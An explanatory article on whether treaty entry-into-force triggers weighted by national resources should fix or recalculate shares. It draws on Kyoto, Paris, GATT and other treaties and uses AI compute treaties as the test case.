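# Fixed or recalculated shares in treaty triggers weighted by national resources, with AI compute as the test case

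## How a treaty trigger weighted by resources works

A treaty among many states usually begins to bind them some time after they agree on its text, once a condition set in the text is met. Many treaties require a certain number of states to ratify. If the number is five, the treaty takes effect among the first five states when the fifth ratifies. Some treaties also require the ratifying states to hold a stated share of some resource between them, and this requirement is a resource-weighted trigger. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases counted emissions, and several shipping conventions count the tonnage of merchant fleets.

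Ratification can take years, and national resources change in the meantime. The drafters therefore have to decide whether to fix each state's share at one date or recalculate it from new figures until the ratifying states reach the threshold. The choice matters little when shares hardly change, but it would matter a good deal for the computing power used to train and run AI systems ("compute"), which grows fast and unevenly across countries.

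None of the AI agreements described below weights its trigger by compute. Any analysis of such a trigger therefore rests on older treaties, arithmetic and data about computing capacity, and cannot be checked against a negotiated AI clause.

### From a finished text to a binding treaty

The history so far of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence shows most of the steps. The convention was produced by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. Adoption settles a treaty's wording but does not by itself bind anyone. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) dates the adoption to 17 May 2024, and TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the text was adopted by the Committee of Ministers, where the foreign ministers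 of the member states meet.

States next signed the treaty at a conference in Vilnius in September 2024. A state that signs declares its support for the treaty but does not yet become a party. Even so, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges it not to take steps that would defeat the object and purpose of the treaty it signed (Portfolio, *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb*, 2026).

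Ratification is a state's final consent to be bound by a treaty, and it is usually the slow part. It may require a vote in parliament, consultation between ministries, a legal review or new domestic rules. The EU signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on 5 September 2024. Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту* reported that the European Parliament later consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, and that the Council of the EU still had to give final approval. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, twenty months after signing it, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

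A state counts towards the trigger once it deposits the document recording its consent with the depositary, an official or body named in the treaty. The depositary announces when the conditions for entry into force have been met. Before the deposit, the state does not count, even if its parliament has approved the treaty and its government has signed the document.

Almost all of these terms appear in one model treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), which would ban AI systems that exceed a set amount of computation. Article XIII opens the treaty to ratification, acceptance or approval by states that have signed it, and to accession by states that have not. It names the Secretary-General of the United Nations as depositary. The deposit of the second instrument of ratification meets the condition for entry into force, and the treaty enters into force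 60 days later. For any state that deposits after that, it enters into force on the 30th day after the state's own deposit.

### Head counts and weighted triggers

Miotti's trigger is a pure head count with a threshold of two. The Council of Europe convention adds a regional quota, requiring five ratifications, at least three of them from the organisation's member states. In September 2026, two years after the signing ceremony, the convention was still not in force and only the EU had deposited an instrument, according to Portfolio. That deposit counts toward the five, but the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states.

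A head count of signatories does not reflect their resources. The convention has at least 21 signatories, including Albania, which Overheid.nl added to the list in June 2026. The United States, Japan and the United Kingdom each count as one, as do Andorra, Liechtenstein and San Marino. Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Iceland could bring the convention into force by ratifying it, after a waiting period, even if the United States and Japan stayed out. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, argues that the convention's future value depends on whether ratifications extend beyond Europe, but the trigger does not require any from outside Europe.

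This may be tolerable for a human rights convention, because each party mostly agrees to regulate conduct within its own borders, and the people there benefit whatever other states do. Miotti's compute treaty, by contrast, would initially limit any one system to 10^24 floating-point operations (elementary calculations). Two states without a large data centre between them could bring that treaty into force, and it would then bind no one able to exceed the limit.

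A trigger that requires only a small number of ratifications still has advantages. It needs no data, so no one can dispute the result. It also starts the treaty's institutions early. Miotti's parties would meet every year in Geneva once the treaty entered into force, and hesitant states could join a body that was already working. The case for weighting by resources is that it protects the first ratifiers. A state that gives up large training runs while its rivals continue may gain very little safety. If the treaty binds no one until the ratifiers hold, for example, 55% of the world's AI compute, that state can ratify early without having to give up its large training runs first.

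The quantity that such a clause tests is coverage:

C = R / (R + N)

R is the amount of the resource that the ratifying states hold, and N is the amount held by the other states that the treaty counts. A treaty can leave some states out of the calculation, and their holdings are then included in neither R nor N.

This example uses invented figures for four states, W, X, Y and Z, and a threshold of 55%. Each state's compute is measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

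| State | Compute in year 1 | Share | Compute in year 2 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 400,000 | 40% | 800,000 | 57.1% |
| X | 300,000 | 30% | 300,000 | 21.4% |
| Y | 200,000 | 20% | 200,000 | 14.3% |
| Z | 100,000 | 10% | 100,000 | 7.1% |

In year 1, X and Y have deposited. R and N are both 500,000, so coverage is 50%, which is below the threshold. If Z also deposits, R rises to 600,000, N falls to 400,000, and coverage rises to 60%, which meets the threshold. The crossing is the moment coverage first reaches the threshold. A rule requiring only three deposits would have given the same result here, but any three states could have satisfied it, including W, Y and Z.

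A drawback of weighting is that it can let one state block entry into force alone. If that state's share is s and the threshold is T, all the others together can reach at most 1 − s, which is less than T whenever s is larger than 1 − T. At a threshold of 55%, any state with a share above 45% has a veto. W has 40% in year 1, so it has no veto.

### Date, document and day of the test

Suppose that Z deliberates for a year before it deposits, and that W doubles its compute in the meantime. X's compute has not changed, but its share has fallen from 30% to 21.4%. A share is a fraction of the total, so when one country builds, the share of every country that did not build falls. If all four states had doubled their compute, no share would have changed. Share drift measures the change as half the sum of the absolute changes in all the shares. Here it is 17.1 percentage points, because W gained that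 much and the other three lost it between them.

When Z deposits, the same deposits and chips give different results depending on which year's shares the clause uses. With the shares of year 1, coverage is 60% and the treaty can proceed toward entry into force. With the shares of year 2, coverage is 600,000 out of 1,400,000, or 42.9%, and the treaty cannot enter into force without W.

Drafters can fix each state's share until entry into force by using figures from a reference date. That date can be in the past, or it can be at or near the treaty's adoption or signature, which produces a snapshot. Alternatively, drafters can use current shares, which are recalculated from new data until the threshold is met.

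The drafters also have to name the document that supplies the figures. The simplest choice is an annex with a table of shares. Any government can add up the shares and see how close the treaty is to its trigger, but any error in the table when delegates adopt it stays there. Recalculated shares need a register or statistical series that someone keeps up to date, and a rule for late corrections. If the series relies on self-reporting, states supply the figures that determine their own weight.

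Part of the difficulty with compute is deciding what to count, as two related drafts show. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second at a standard precision. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses 990 trillion. This difference doesn't affect a country's share, because the unit appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out. But the share does depend on which chips are counted. Both drafts register only clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues apply that limit to memory as well as computing speed, while the other draft applies it only to speed. Either register would understate the compute of a country whose chips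 sit in many small clusters, and some clusters would appear in only one of the registers.

Finally, the drafters must choose when to test whether the threshold has been met. This is simple under fixed shares, because only a deposit can raise coverage and the depositary can check the sum whenever one arrives. Under current shares, coverage also changes with the data, so it could cross the threshold on a day when nobody deposits anything, because a state outside the treaty has retired a generation of old chips. Coverage could also pass the threshold and later fall back below it. If Z deposits in March of year 2, when the latest published figures are still those of year 1, coverage is 60%; if the clause prescribes a test on 31 December with that day's figures, it is 42.9%. The drafters can make the first crossing final, so that construction elsewhere cannot undo it. If they do not, and the treaty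 has a waiting period like Miotti's 60 days, states could dispute whether the ratifiers must still meet the threshold when that period ends.

### What the AI drafts leave open

Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have written the most detailed of these AI drafts. Their agreement, led by the United States and China, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and bring almost all AI chips under monitoring. Its fifteen articles contain no clause on signature, ratification, deposit or entry into force, and so no trigger, weighted or not. Several provisions nevertheless depend on a date of entry into force. Article V gives the parties 120 days from that date to gather their larger clusters into declared facilities, and Article XIV calls a review conference three years after it. The draft that accompanies the book also counts deadlines from entry into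 force, but its closing articles, on revision, withdrawal and duration, set no condition for it. Political proposals are vaguer. The European Parliament, in a resolution that passed by 405 votes to 133, called for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation for technologies with global security implications. The Brussels Times' report on the resolution, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*, mentions no terms of entry into force.

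Scher and colleagues argue in their commentary that no agreement would be viable unless both the United States and China were parties. This suggests one possible answer, a clause that names the two countries and makes their deposits the condition for entry into force. Such a clause would achieve much of the purpose of a weighted trigger without requiring any measurement. But if a third country became a large holder of compute before the treaty entered into force, the clause would not reflect the change, whereas a test based on current shares would.

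A drafter who wanted to add a compute-weighted trigger to this text would have to get each party's share from a source other than the treaty's own registers. The parties submit their registers of chip clusters within 120 days after entry into force and update them at least every 90 days from then on, so the figures would not exist until after the trigger had been met.

The appendices to the draft suggest some candidates. Scher and colleagues want states to use their intelligence services before entry into force to estimate how much compute others have and where it is. They expect data centres of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents to be hard to hide, think intelligence services can probably find sites down to about 10,000, and say it is unclear whether they could find sites of 1,000. These estimates might be good enough for national shares if most of the world's compute is in large sites.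 In their gradual path to the agreement, the United States and China would also exchange yearly disclosures on their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of data centres, and other countries would volunteer the number of their data centres above a certain size. But the bilateral disclosures would be confidential, and a depositary who announces that coverage has passed 55% should be able to show how the figure was calculated. The voluntary disclosures would be easier to publish, but they would give only the number of data centres, not their capacity.

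## Kyoto: shares fixed at 1990 emissions

Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol on 11 December 1997 as a supplement to the Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 United Nations climate treaty. The Protocol limited the emissions of the industrialised countries, called "Annex I parties" after the convention's list of them. Its trigger weighted each of these countries by its 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The Protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005, when those figures were more than fourteen years old.

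### What Article 25 requires

Article 25 of the Kyoto Protocol sets two conditions for its entry into force. At least 55 parties to the climate convention must deposit an instrument of ratification or an equivalent instrument, and the Annex I parties among them must account for at least 55% of total Annex I carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The Protocol enters into force on the ninetieth day after both conditions are met. For a state that deposits later, it enters into force ninety days after that state's deposit.

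The first condition is a minimum number of parties, and any party to the convention can count towards it. Developing countries count here but not towards the second condition, so when China and India deposited their instruments in August 2002, each raised the number of parties by one without changing emissions coverage. This matches the obligations, since the Protocol set emission limits only for industrialised countries. The European Community could deposit an instrument alongside its member states, but under paragraph 4 it did not count in addition to theirs.

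Paragraph 2 fixes the shares by defining 1990 emissions as the amount that the Annex I parties had reported on or before 11 December 1997, the day the protocol was adopted. The figures had to appear in their first national communications, which the climate convention requires. A state could not change its weight by later measuring its 1990 emissions more accurately, and a state that sent its first report after the deadline had no weight.

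The condition on emissions took much longer to meet than the condition on the number of states. According to the United Nations list of deposits, Iceland made the 55th deposit on 23 May 2002. Only three of those 55 states, the Czech Republic, Romania and Iceland, had emissions that counted toward the second condition, and coverage stood at 2.5%. By the end of that month, the fifteen members of the European Community, Norway and Slovakia had raised it to 27.4%, and Japan's deposit on 4 June raised it to 36.0%. Coverage was 44.4% after Switzerland deposited in July 2003, and did not change again until Russia's deposit on 18 November 2004 raised it to 61.8%. If the number of states had been the only condition, the Protocol would have entered into force in August 2002, two and a half years earlier than it did.

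### The official table and the states missing from it

The convention's secretariat compiled the reported amounts into a table, which UNFCCC published with the report of the Kyoto conference. The table lists 34 states with total emissions of 13,728 million tonnes. It is not part of the Protocol, but paragraph 2 so limits the choice of figures that the table could serve the purpose of an annex.

| State | CO2 in 1990 (million tonnes) | Share |
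|---|---|---|
| United States | 4,957 | 36.1% |
| Russia | 2,389 | 17.4% |
| Japan | 1,173 | 8.5% |
| Germany | 1,012 | 7.4% |
| United Kingdom | 584 | 4.3% |
| Canada | 457 | 3.3% |
| Italy | 429 | 3.1% |
| Poland | 415 | 3.0% |
| France | 367 | 2.7% |
| Australia | 289 | 2.1% |
| 24 other states | 1,656 | 12.1% |

The United States' share was too small to block the Protocol alone, but it and Russia together held 53.5%, so the Protocol could not enter into force without at least one of them. After the United States withdrew from the process, Russia could block it alone. Japan nearly could too, because the 32 states left without the United States and Japan held 55.3%, just enough for entry into force if every large state among them ratified.

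According to the secretariat's note, the table's 34 rows are the Annex I parties that had submitted their first national communications by 11 December 1997. Annex B of the Protocol, which lists the emission limits, also includes Croatia, Lithuania, Slovenia and Ukraine. These four countries had limits under the treaty, but their emissions did not count towards bringing it into force. The European Community is also in Annex B but not in the table, because its emissions were those of its member states, which have their own rows.

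Ukraine was the only large omission from the table. UNFCCC's *National greenhouse gas inventory data for the period 1990–2004* (2006) puts its 1990 emissions at 719 million tonnes, which would have placed it fifth, between Germany and the United Kingdom. When Ukraine deposited its instrument of ratification in April 2004, it added one to the number of parties, which had passed 55 two years earlier, but did not increase the share of 1990 emissions covered.

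Russia's deposit would still have taken coverage past the threshold if the table had included the four omitted countries. With their 1990 figures from the 2006 report (1986 for Slovenia), coverage is 47.3% just before Russia's deposit and 63.7% just after it.

### The same deposits weighed by 2004 emissions

The test below shows what would have happened if Article 25 had used current shares instead. It keeps the same 34 states and the deposits made by 18 November 2004, and changes only the year of the emissions. The ratifiers are all the states in the table except the United States, Australia, Liechtenstein and Monaco. The 2004 emissions come from the 2006 UNFCCC report and, like those in the official table, exclude land use and forestry. The results are calculated from published figures and are not an official count.

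| | Share in 1990 | Share in 2004 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 36.1% | 42.0% | +5.9 |
| Russia | 17.4% | 11.4% | −6.0 |
| Japan | 8.5% | 9.0% | +0.5 |
| Germany | 7.4% | 6.2% | −1.2 |
| Canada | 3.3% | 4.2% | +0.8 |
| Poland | 3.0% | 2.2% | −0.8 |
| Australia | 2.1% | 2.7% | +0.6 |
| Coverage (30 ratifiers) | 61.8% | 55.3% | −6.5 |

In 2004 the ratifiers emitted 7,873 million tonnes and the four other states 6,370 million, so coverage is 7,873 / 14,243, or 55.3%. On these figures the Protocol would still have passed its threshold on the day Russia deposited its ratification, but by 0.3 percentage points instead of 6.8. Coverage is 55.7% with 2003 emissions and 55.4% with 2002 emissions, so the threshold is passed whichever of the three years is used.

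With the 1990 shares, the absence of any one ratifier would have kept coverage below 55% only if that ratifier was Russia, Japan or Germany. With the 2004 shares, the absence of any one of 25 of the 30 ratifiers would have done so, including emitters as small as Norway and Slovakia. Only Estonia, Iceland, Latvia, Luxembourg and New Zealand could each have stayed out without changing the result.

Coverage also depends on which states are counted. By 2006 the convention had 40 Annex I states, not counting the European Community. If all 40 are included in the sum for 2004, coverage is 55.1%. Turkey accounts for much of the difference. It joined the climate convention in February 2004, did not ratify the Protocol until 2009, and emitted 242 million tonnes in 2004. Including it lowers coverage by 0.9 points, even though joining the convention was not a decision about Kyoto. A rule that uses current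 shares must therefore also specify whether to use the current list of states.

Share drift between 1990 and 2004 was 9.8 percentage points, or about 0.7 a year. Most of it was a shift from Russia, whose carbon dioxide emissions fell by about a third, to the United States, whose emissions rose by about a fifth. Their combined share barely changed, from 53.5% to 53.4%. Coverage fell so much because Russia had ratified and the United States had not. If both had stayed out, the coverage of the remaining ratifiers would have fallen by only half a point. The coverage of a given group of ratifiers cannot change by more than the share drift, and it comes close to that limit only when the states losing share are mostly inside the treaty and the states gaining share are mostly outside, or the reverse.

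The assumption that the deposits would have been the same is doubtful, because governments that knew the margin was so thin might have ratified earlier, later or on other terms.

### What the fixed year bought

From December 1997 any government could work out which combinations of states would be enough to bring the protocol into force, and those combinations stayed the same for seven years. A rule based on current shares would have lacked up-to-date data in November 2004, when Russia's deposit decided the matter. Under the convention's reporting rules, an inventory covers the years up to two years before its submission, so the newest inventories then available would have described 2002. Russia's data were even less current. Its inventory of October 2006 was its first under the annual reporting rules since 2000, and it supplied the data informally, before completing its own approval procedure.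 For the previous year's report, the secretariat had extrapolated Russia's latest figures. Russia's weight would therefore have been based on an old inventory or an estimate, and any state that disliked the outcome could have contested it.

Late corrections would also have caused disputes. In 2006, according to UNFCCC, 34 parties recalculated their inventories, and for seven of them total greenhouse gas emissions in the base year changed by more than 5%. On the 2004 figures, correcting United States emissions alone upward by 1.2% would have pushed coverage below the threshold. Even the 1990 figures were revised. The official table gives Spain 261 million tonnes for that year, while the 2006 report gives it 229 million, about 12% less. Because of paragraph 2, that revision did not affect the trigger.

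The fixed year also meant that no state could change its weight by changing its emissions. This was especially important for Kyoto because the Protocol was meant to reduce emissions, the same quantity its trigger measured. If the trigger had used current shares, a ratifier that cut its emissions early would have lowered coverage and helped keep the treaty out of force. A non-ratifier that emitted more would have had the same effect. Ratifiers would therefore have had a reason to delay cuts until the treaty took effect. With the 2004 figures, a further cut of only 1.2% by the 30 ratifiers would have taken coverage below 55%.

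The drafters also kept the trigger separate from the emission limits in their choice of base year. Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland and Romania measured their limits against years before 1990 because they were moving from planned to market economies. Poland used 1988, when it emitted 477 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with 415 million in the official table for 1990. The earlier base years gave these countries more room to emit without increasing their weight under Article 25.

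### What it cost

The drawback of fixing the weights was that they no longer matched actual emissions. When the Protocol crossed its threshold, the ratifiers held 61.8% of the group's 1990 emissions but about 55% of its emissions at the time. The United States produced 42% of the 34 states' emissions but counted for 36%. Russia's ratification counted for six percentage points more than its actual share of emissions.

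Russia could hold up the Protocol by delaying ratification because of the threshold and the American withdrawal, not because shares were fixed at 1990 emissions. If every state in the table except the United States and Russia had ratified, coverage would have been 46.5% with the 1990 shares and 46.6% with those of 2004, so without the United States the treaty needed Russia under either rule. The 1990 figures did give Russia a larger share, and perhaps some prestige with it.

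Most of the mismatch built up before delegates adopted the text in 1997. By 1995, Russia's share of the group's emissions had already fallen to 13.0% and that of the United States had risen to 40.1%. The 30 later ratifiers would have covered 57.6% of emissions using the 1995 figures, so about two-thirds of the fall from 61.8% to 55.3% had already happened. Using data from close to the adoption date, as the Paris Agreement later did, would have removed most of the error if the parties could have reported the data in time.

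Ratification then took another seven years, partly because the Protocol was unfinished. Boisson de Chazournes recounts in *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* that many signatories did not want to ratify the Protocol before they knew the detailed rules for carrying it out. Talks on those rules nearly broke down in December 2000 and ended only in November 2001, with the Marrakesh Accords. Nobody choosing a reference year in 1997 could have known how long ratification would take.

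Writing in 2008, Boisson de Chazournes expected some rapidly industrialising countries outside Annex I to catch up with the developed countries in emissions within the Protocol's first commitment period, 2008 to 2012. Article 25 gave those countries no weight in the trigger, and updating the figures for the Annex I parties every year would not have changed that.

### A shorter gap: the Montreal Protocol

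The Montreal Protocol on substances that deplete the ozone layer, adopted on 16 September 1987, had already measured shares in a fixed past year. Its Article 16 required at least eleven deposits, from states or regional organisations that represented at least two-thirds of the estimated global consumption of the controlled substances in 1986. The article set 1 January 1989 as the date of entry into force if the conditions were met by then, and the Protocol entered into force on that day.

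Only two years had passed since the end of the reference year, compared with fourteen for Kyoto. If consumption shares had drifted at the same pace as Kyoto's emission shares, they would have moved by about 1.4 points, too little to matter unless the ratifiers' combined share was very close to two-thirds. Markets for industrial chemicals may well change faster than national emissions, but they would have had to change many times faster to match Kyoto's total drift.

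The Montreal clause was also looser than Kyoto's. It was based on estimated consumption but did not specify whose estimate counted, whereas Kyoto's paragraph 2 specified both the reports and the last day for submitting them. Because the Montreal clause counted consumption worldwide, an exact table would have been harder to draw up, since it needed a figure for every country and not just for the industrialised ones that had reported.

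## Shares fixed when the treaty is adopted

A snapshot rule uses figures from around the time of adoption, which would have removed most of the error in Kyoto's shares. Drafters of a compute treaty would probably consider this rule first, because the shares don't have to be recalculated while states ratify. The treaty can either describe which figures count, as the Paris Agreement does, or list the shares in a table.

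### Paris: the latest report from each country

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the climate treaty that followed Kyoto, on 12 December 2015. Under Article 21, it enters into force thirty days after at least 55 parties to the climate convention have deposited their instruments, provided those parties together account for an estimated 55% of global greenhouse gas emissions. Every party to the convention counts towards both conditions, including China, India and the other developing countries whose emissions Kyoto's condition did not count. The article defines global emissions as the most up-to-date amounts that the parties had communicated by the day of adoption.

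That definition sets a deadline for reports but no common year for the emissions in them. Industrialised countries sent in an inventory every year, while many developing countries had reported only once or twice. The official table, UNFCCC's *Information provided in accordance with paragraph 104 of decision 1/CP.21*, therefore adds up emissions from years as far apart as 1990 and 2013. These are some of its rows, with all gases converted to the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming:

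| Party | Emissions (million tonnes) | Year of the figure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 7,466 | 2005 | 20.1% |
| United States | 6,650 | 2013 | 17.9% |
| European Union (28 states) | 4,488 | 2013 | 12.1% |
| Russia | 2,799 | 2013 | 7.5% |
| India | 1,524 | 2000 | 4.1% |
| Japan | 1,408 | 2013 | 3.8% |
| Brazil | 924 | 2010 | 2.5% |
| Indonesia | 554 | 2000 | 1.5% |
| Tanzania | 41 | 1990 | 0.1% |
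| All parties | 37,168 | 1990 to 2013 | 100% |

Half of the total comes from 41 states with figures for 2013, most of them industrialised. These states gained weight at the expense of countries whose emissions had grown since their last report, above all China and India. For example, if both countries' emissions had risen by half between the year in the table and 2013, and every other figure stayed the same, China's share would be 26.9% instead of 20.1%, and India's 5.5% instead of 4.1%. The United States' share would fall to 16.0% and the EU's to 10.8%.

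A larger share helps a state that wants to hold out. China, the United States and India together have 42.1% in the official table, so the other parties, with 57.9%, could have brought the agreement into force without them. On the supposed figures the three have 48.3% and could have blocked it. The old figures therefore gave China and India less power to block the agreement by holding out. They also made the two countries' ratification count for less, since China's ratification added 20.1 points to coverage when it might have added almost 27.

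The table also contains figures that are hard to believe. It lists Sierra Leone, one of the world's poorest countries, at 365 million tonnes in 2000, more than Spain emitted in 2013. Niue, a Pacific island with fewer than 2,000 inhabitants, is listed at nearly as much as Iceland. Article 21 uses the figure each party communicated, whether or not it is accurate, so Sierra Leone's ratification counted as almost 1% of world emissions. Five parties, including Libya and South Sudan, have no figure, so their ratifications could count toward the required 55 parties but not toward the required share of emissions.

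The UNFCCC secretariat acknowledges in a note to the table that the total is not an accurate estimate of global emissions, because the data come from different years, and limits its use to Article 21. The secretariat also left out emissions from land use and forestry, which many parties had not reported or had estimated by different methods. This lowered the weight of countries such as Brazil and Indonesia, where clearing forests causes a large part of emissions.

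None of this did much harm in practice. Countries rushed to ratify the Paris Agreement, and it entered into force on 4 November 2016, less than eleven months after its adoption, so the shares had little time to become more outdated. Nearly all of the error was already in the table when the agreement was adopted. The problem would be worse in a compute treaty that copied the wording of Article 21, since a country that had doubled its chips since its last report would be credited with only half of what it held. Using a common date for all countries would avoid this, but someone would have to estimate the compute of countries that had no figure for that date.

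### A table of points in a tax convention

A treaty that contains its own table needs no rule about reports. In October 2023 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that hosts negotiations on international tax rules, published a convention on taxing the largest multinational companies. According to the OECD's *Inclusive Framework releases new multilateral convention to address tax challenges of globalisation* (2023), the convention would move some rights to tax these companies to the countries where their markets are. Negotiators call the profit concerned "Amount A".

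Article 48 of the OECD's *Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One* requires 30 deposits from states that together have at least 600 points. An annex assigns points to 18 jurisdictions and zero to all others. Each jurisdiction's points represent its share, in thousandths, of the parent companies that the negotiators initially expected the convention to cover. The points add up to 999, presumably because of rounding.

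The United States has 486 points, China 94, Hong Kong 88, France 56 and the United Kingdom 49. All jurisdictions other than the United States have 513 points in total, so the convention cannot enter into force without it. If the United States ratifies, France, the United Kingdom and Belgium would bring the total to exactly 600, and the other 26 ratifiers could all be states with no points.

Once ratifications reach 600 points, the depositary calls a meeting of the ratifying states, which decide whether to bring the convention into force and on what date. A decision needs a majority of those states and, again, 600 points. This gives the United States a second veto, which it could use after ratifying.

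The convention allows the points to be updated, but too late to affect the trigger. Article 47 leaves the updating to a conference of the parties, which first meets after entry into force. If ratification took ten years and the American share of the parent companies fell to 390 points in that time, the other jurisdictions would hold about 610, enough to pass the threshold alone. But they would still have only 513 in the annex. The updated points do affect whether a withdrawal ends the convention. It terminates if the remaining parties have fewer than 550 points, as they would on the original table if the United States withdrew.

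Negotiators had not agreed on the text by January 2025, according to EY (2025). On 20 January the United States ended its participation through a presidential memorandum, as Digital Policy Alert's *US implementation of OECD/G20 Inclusive Framework Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A* records. Under the published points and threshold, the other countries cannot proceed without the United States. They could still agree on a lower threshold or a different table of points, because the published text was not yet open for signature. Such a change becomes much harder once states have adopted a treaty and some parliaments have approved it with the old numbers.

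### GATT: a table that governments did update

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947 governed much of world trade until the World Trade Organization (WTO) took over in 1995. An early draft would have brought it into force after a set number of governments accepted it. A working party of five countries preferred a threshold based on share of trade and proposed 85%. According to the United Nations Economic and Social Council's *Report of the Tariff Negotiations Working Party*, this figure would require most of the important trading countries to accept the agreement but allow a few to stay out.

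The drafters had to choose a period that represented normal trade, although a world war had recently ended. They averaged 1938, the last normal year before the war, with the latest twelve months for which they had statistics. They had to estimate the recent figures for Burma, Ceylon, China, Lebanon-Syria, South Africa and most dependent territories, but they considered the possible error small. Such an average suits a resource that has been disrupted and may recover, but it would be a poor choice for one that grows quickly, because the older figures would pull down the share of every fast-growing country.

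The resulting table became Annex H of the agreement. In the text reproduced by Papers Past, a digital archive of New Zealand newspapers and official documents, the United Kingdom has 25.7% of the trade and the United States 25.2%. Each had a veto because the threshold was 85%. India and Pakistan, which had just become separate states, shared one figure and were to agree later how to divide it.

By the mid-1950s the table no longer matched the membership, because West Germany, Italy and several others had joined and China had left. At a review session in 1954 and 1955, governments negotiated a new Annex H based on average trade from 1949 to 1953. The WTO's *Article XXVI Acceptance, Entry into Force and Registration* reproduces it with two columns of percentages. The first column applied if governments with 85% of the trade accepted the agreement before Japan joined. Otherwise the second column,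 which included Japan, applied. In the second column the United States has 20.1% and the United Kingdom 19.8%, so each kept its veto.

Changing the table required an amending protocol, which entered into force on 7 October 1957, when the newest trade figures in the table were almost four years old. Japan had joined in 1955, so the first column was obsolete before it took effect. Under GATT's rules, such an amendment could take effect once two-thirds of the member governments had accepted it. This procedure is demanding for correcting a statistical table and would hardly be practical every year.

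The amendment was possible only because governments had been applying GATT provisionally since 1948. They met regularly, had a secretariat and could change the text even though its trigger had never been met. A treaty not yet in force usually has no body that can amend it, so its signatories would have to negotiate a separate agreement to change the shares. Provisional application is therefore one way to keep a table of shares up to date.

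It also removed most of the reason to meet the trigger. When the working party asked delegations in 1947, their answers suggested that the agreement might enter into force definitively about six months after signature, but it never did. Liberia accepted the agreement definitively in 1950 and withdrew in 1953. Haiti accepted it definitively in 1952, but its share in the new table was 0.1%, and the trigger required 85%.

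Provisional application already gave governments the tariff cuts and let them keep older laws that conflicted with much of the agreement. In 1955 they agreed that a government could accept GATT definitively and still keep those laws if it listed them and let the other members review its progress every year. Definitive acceptance therefore offered governments little they did not already have and brought more scrutiny, and updating the percentages could not change that. Members considered the question again in 1965, 1977 and 1990, but Haiti was still the only one to have accepted definitively when the WTO replaced GATT.

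### The test-ban treaty: a list without shares

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted on 10 September 1996, fixes a list of states but does not weight them. It enters into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it. This is equivalent to a weighted trigger with a threshold of 100%, so each of the 44 states has a veto.

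Negotiators used nuclear reactors to choose the states on the list. A state is on it if it belonged to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty, on 18 June 1996, took part in that year's session, and appeared in either of two International Atomic Energy Agency lists of countries with reactors, published in December 1995 and April 1996. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex 1 to the Treaty*, several governments insisted on including the five recognised nuclear powers and three "threshold states", among them Israel, but others did not want a list that looked arbitrary or named only those eight. Having reactors was a criterion with some connection to nuclear weapons. On 17 June the Conference had decided to admit Israel and other new members, so the negotiators used the next day's membership.

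The list of states in Annex 2 cannot be updated as countries open or close reactors. The United Arab Emirates started its first nuclear power reactor in 2020 and is not on the list, and a listed state that closed its last reactor would stay on it. The Federation of American Scientists describes a procedure for adding states to Annex 1, which sorts countries into regions, but none for Annex 2. Parties can propose amendments only after the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by all 44 listed states.

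The United Nations disarmament office's page *History of the Treaty* lists nine of the 44 states as not having ratified: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia had ratified but withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty has not entered into force because every listed state must ratify it. A newer reactor list would not have helped, because all nine have reactors and would be on it too. A compute treaty that named every country with a large data centre and required all of them to ratify would run the same risk, however recent its list.

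### A date in the past or a date announced in advance

If drafters choose a reference date that has already passed, no state can raise its weight by building more. But every government can work out which date suits it best, so the choice of date becomes part of the bargaining. The negotiators of the test-ban treaty knew which states their date would bring in. Under Kyoto, Russia had more weight with the 1990 figures than it would have had with the 1995 figures.

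A date announced in advance, such as the last day of the year after adoption, makes this harder to calculate. It also gives governments time to agree on a method and count their chips in the same way on the same day, which would prevent the mixture of years in the Paris table. But they adopt the treaty without knowing their weights. Suppose the four invented states in the earlier example adopt the treaty in year 1. If they use that year's figures, the other three can bring it into force without W. If they announce a count for year 2, W gains a veto that it did not have when they agreed on the threshold. W might also build more before the announced date than it otherwise would have.

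A date of adoption can belong to either kind. Negotiators in Paris knew in advance when their conference would end, and a government could have submitted a new report before then. But the report would have covered past emissions, so the government could still choose which report counted but could not change the emissions in it. Compute figures could be much more recent. Some AI treaty drafts propose registers that states would update every 90 days after entry into force. If states kept such registers before adoption, a clause that used the latest figures at adoption would measure chips installed only months earlier. Circulating a draft with that clause would in effect announce the date in advance.

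Drafters could avoid this by choosing a day before the negotiations opened. But they would depend on whatever records existed for that day, made before anyone had agreed which chips to count. Some shares would have to be estimated, as they were for GATT in 1947, and governments would have to accept those estimates before adopting the table.

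## Shares recalculated until the threshold is met

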